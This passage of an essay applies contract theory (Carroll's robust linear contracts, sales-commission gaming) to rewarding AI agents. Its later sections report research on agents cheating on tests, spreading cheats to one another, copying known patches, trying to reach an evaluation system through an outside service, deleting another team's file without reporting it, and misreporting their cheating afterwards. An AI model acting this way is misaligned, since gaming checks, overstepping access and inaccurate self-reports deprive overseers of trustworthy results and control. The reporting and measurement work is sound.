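which is false, because a* costs more. It makes no difference whether the contract is binary or linear, or whether n is ten or ten million. Frick and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. A principal who faces it has to find a new kind of signal, make a′ impossible or make honest work as cheap as a′.

### Carroll's guarantee

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but has no idea what else he can do. The action he chooses produces output, such as profit, and she keeps whatever she doesn't pay him. Both are risk-neutral, and the wage can't fall below zero. She judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could leave her with, whatever else the agent can do.

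Suppose the designer knows of one action the agent can take, which yields an output of 100 and costs him 25, and she offers him half of the output. The known action would leave him with 50 − 25 = 25, so he will choose another only if it leaves him with at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, his pay must average at least 25 whatever he does. She receives as much as he does, so her share must also average at least 25.

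She may well get no more than that. If the agent finds a costless action that yields slightly over 50, he will prefer it, and each of them will receive slightly over 25. The known action would have given her 50.

For a known action with average output E[y] and cost c, a contract that gives the agent a share α guarantees the principal

[(1 − α)/α] × (α E[y] − c)

A share of 30 percent guarantees her about 12 in this example, and a share of 75 percent about 17. The best share is √(c/E[y]), which here is √0.25 = ½, and it guarantees

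(√E[y] − √c)² = (10 − 5)² = 25

Carroll proves that no other form of contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear contract does. For any contract, he plots the agent's average pay against average output for every action the agent might have. He finds the worst point for the principal at which the agent still gets at least as much as the known actions offer. He then draws a straight line that touches the plotted region at that point, and treats the line as a new contract. The line pays at least as much as the old contract at every level of output, so the known actions are worth at least as much to the agent as before. The relation between the agent's payoff and the principal's that secured the old guarantee also still holds. The linear contract therefore guarantees the principal at least as much as the old one.

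How much she would lose by using a single bonus depends on what the known action yields. If it always yields exactly 100, a bonus of 50 for reaching 100 also guarantees her 25. If it instead yields 50 or 150 with equal probability, the best single bonus is about 87 for an output of 150. That guarantees her only about 13, because the agent could do just as well with a costless gamble that yields 150 about 21 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. Paying the agent half of the output would still guarantee her 25.

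Carroll's result is compatible with that of Frick and colleagues because the two vary different things. Frick and colleagues fix the list of actions and let the number of signals grow, while Carroll uses a single measure of output and lets the list grow. He points out that if the principal knew the full list, the best contract would generally not be linear. With two known actions and a risk-neutral agent, it would be the contract described earlier, a prize paid rarely and only for the strongest possible evidence. A principal who accepts that the list may be incomplete has to replace that strict pass mark with a linear contract, which has no pass mark.

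Carroll's guarantee assumes a floor on wages, without which the principal could sell the business to the agent for 75 and face no uncertainty. It also assumes that the agent has little to gain from bad actions apart from pay. If an action could bring him a private benefit of up to b, the guarantee would fall to (√E[y] − √(c + b))². In the example, a possible benefit of 11 lowers the guarantee from 25 to 16, and one of 75 lowers it to zero. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where, for instance, the agent might steal all the output.

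### When the score is only a proxy

Carroll's principal pays the agent a share of the very thing she wants, but a grader rewards a score. If she pays half of the score instead of half of the output, an average wage of at least 25 proves only that the score averages at least 50. A costless trick that produces a score of 100 and no output would earn the agent 50, twice what he gets from honest work, and she would lose 50. (A developer, whose rewards are free, would lose only the useful work.)

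The designer keeps part of her guarantee if she can limit how far the score might exceed output. Suppose she knows that no strategy can raise the average score more than 10 above the average output. An average score of at least 50 then means an average output of at least 40, and her guarantee falls from 25 to 15. If the score could overstate output by 25 or more, she would have no guarantee.

Developers seldom know such a limit, and it can be very large when the reward is the share of tests passed. The empty patch, for example, would earn 98 percent of the reward. Carroll's theorem therefore does not support giving partial credit on test suites or using raw reward-model scores.

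Examples of people gaming a proxy are easy to find. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. Higher scores would normally have been good evidence of better teaching.

### Adjusting effort along the way

An agent who sees his results as they come in can also adjust his effort to them. Suppose the twenty tests check twenty separate jobs in sequence, and the worker sees each result. A careful worker reaches his twelfth success after about thirteen jobs, and then has no reason to be careful with the other seven. If he has only three successes after twelve jobs, he can no longer reach twelve, and again has no reason to try. Under the linear contract, every success adds half a unit of utility, whatever happened before. Frick and colleagues' remedy is a separate test for every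 stage, but this slows convergence.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) analyzes an agent who adjusts his effort continuously. The principal could base pay on the whole history of results, but the best contract is a linear function of the final total. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let him "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions" of the accounts.

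Carroll disagrees with this interpretation. The agent in Holmström and Milgrom's model has constant absolute risk aversion, so his past earnings don't affect his attitude to further risk. He faces the same problem at every moment, so the best incentive is always the same, which makes his total pay linear. On this reading, the result depends on every moment being alike and would not necessarily hold for an agent who becomes more willing to take risks as he gets richer. Holmström and Milgrom suspected that no traditional model could fully explain the robustness of linear rules.

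### Salespeople near a threshold

Many sales contracts pay a higher commission rate once a salesperson's total passes some level. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15 percent on anything above that. Two deals of $1 million earn $100,000 in commission if they close in different quarters, and $200,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson would gladly offer the second customer a 20 percent discount to sign early. He would still earn $170,000, while his employer would lose $200,000 in revenue.

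Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found this behavior at a leading software vendor. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their commission, and this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of revenue. Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) suggests why vendors might keep such plans anyway. An experienced salesforce would suspect that any new plan was meant to lower its pay, and the resulting discord and departures might cost more than the plan saved. In a comment there, a reader with 25 years in the industry blamed end-of-quarter discounts mainly on managers who push their staff to close every possible deal. That pressure presumably exists in every quarter, whereas Larkin compared quarters in which the salesperson had more to gain with quarters in which they had less.

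In car sales, some of the harm falls on customers. Jansen, Pierce and colleagues found that among the quarter of customers with the largest loan payments relative to their income, default rates rose from 13.6 percent to 19.7 percent for sales made on the last day of the month. The lenders who bought the loans didn't seem to lose money as a result.

The pattern also appears in company accounts. Steenburgh summarizes a 1998 study by Oyer, who found that firms in many industries tend to report more revenue in the last quarter of their fiscal year and less in the first.

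Thresholds can also distort supervision. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower their quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13 to 15 percent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

These studies are good evidence that people exploit bends and jumps in a pay scale, but weaker evidence about binary contracts, because accelerating commissions have many pay levels. They also do not show that the firms should have used linear pay, since a steep commission may motivate extra effort, which a measure of mispricing leaves out.

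### Do trained models behave in the same way?

A coding agent that can run the tests itself is like a salesperson who knows his running total. Once every test passes, a binary reward and a reward based on the pass rate are both at their maximum, so the agent gets no more reward for further work, such as handling inputs that the tests don't cover.

The models trained under Egashira and colleagues' lenient grader stopped improving because nearly all their responses earned the same score. This resembles a salesperson's coasting, but a salesperson eases off because he expects no further reward.

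*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) adds evidence that models target the checker. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

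Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents in economic models would drop a strategy they had just seen fail, so incentives alone don't explain this. Once one agent discovers a cheat, all the others can thus use it too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

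#### Cheats that leave the same test results

Indistinguishable actions also occur in AI evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term solution contamination for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have. It gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the repair tasks described at the beginning. If an agent copies a correct patch, the tests give the same results as if it had worked out the repair itself, so no reward based on those results can favor the honest solution. A user who only wants the bug fixed may not mind, but the score no longer measures the agent's ability.

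How often the trained model cheats then depends on how often it cheated and how often it solved the task honestly before training. Suppose it starts by solving a task honestly in 20 percent of responses and cheating undetectably in 5 percent, and the rest fail. Under the formula for a KL-penalized policy, equally rewarded responses keep their relative proportions, so once training has eliminated the failures, 20 percent of responses are cheats. On a harder task that the model initially solves honestly only 1 percent of the time, the same 5 percent rate of cheating would grow to 83 percent.

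Evaluators therefore check more than the final result. NIST used a tool to search transcripts of the agents' work, then had people confirm the cases that NIST reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, in which models search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut to the goal that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI regards the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss cases.

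One task was impossible to solve because the evaluators had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation system. The attempt failed and did no damage. Honest work can't earn anything on such a task, however the reward is structured.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Self-reports therefore seem to add little information about whether a model cheated.

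#### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

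The table gives the results for eight of the models as of early December 2026.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates differ widely even between models from the same developer. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial influence. Neither set of results separates models trained on binary rewards from those trained on graded ones, so they don't show which form of reward leads to more cheating. A low rate also applies only to the scenarios tested. An agent that seldom cheats on office tasks may cheat more often when asked to break into a simulated computer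 system.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures cheating without human or AI judges by planting exploits in programming and command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This adds a previously unlisted action to the designer's list, along with a signal that reveals it. The paper also varies how much the instructions disclose about the exploit, to test whether a general warning prevents cheats that the prompt doesn't anticipate. The method counts only planted exploits, so an agent that avoids all of them may still use one that nobody has found.
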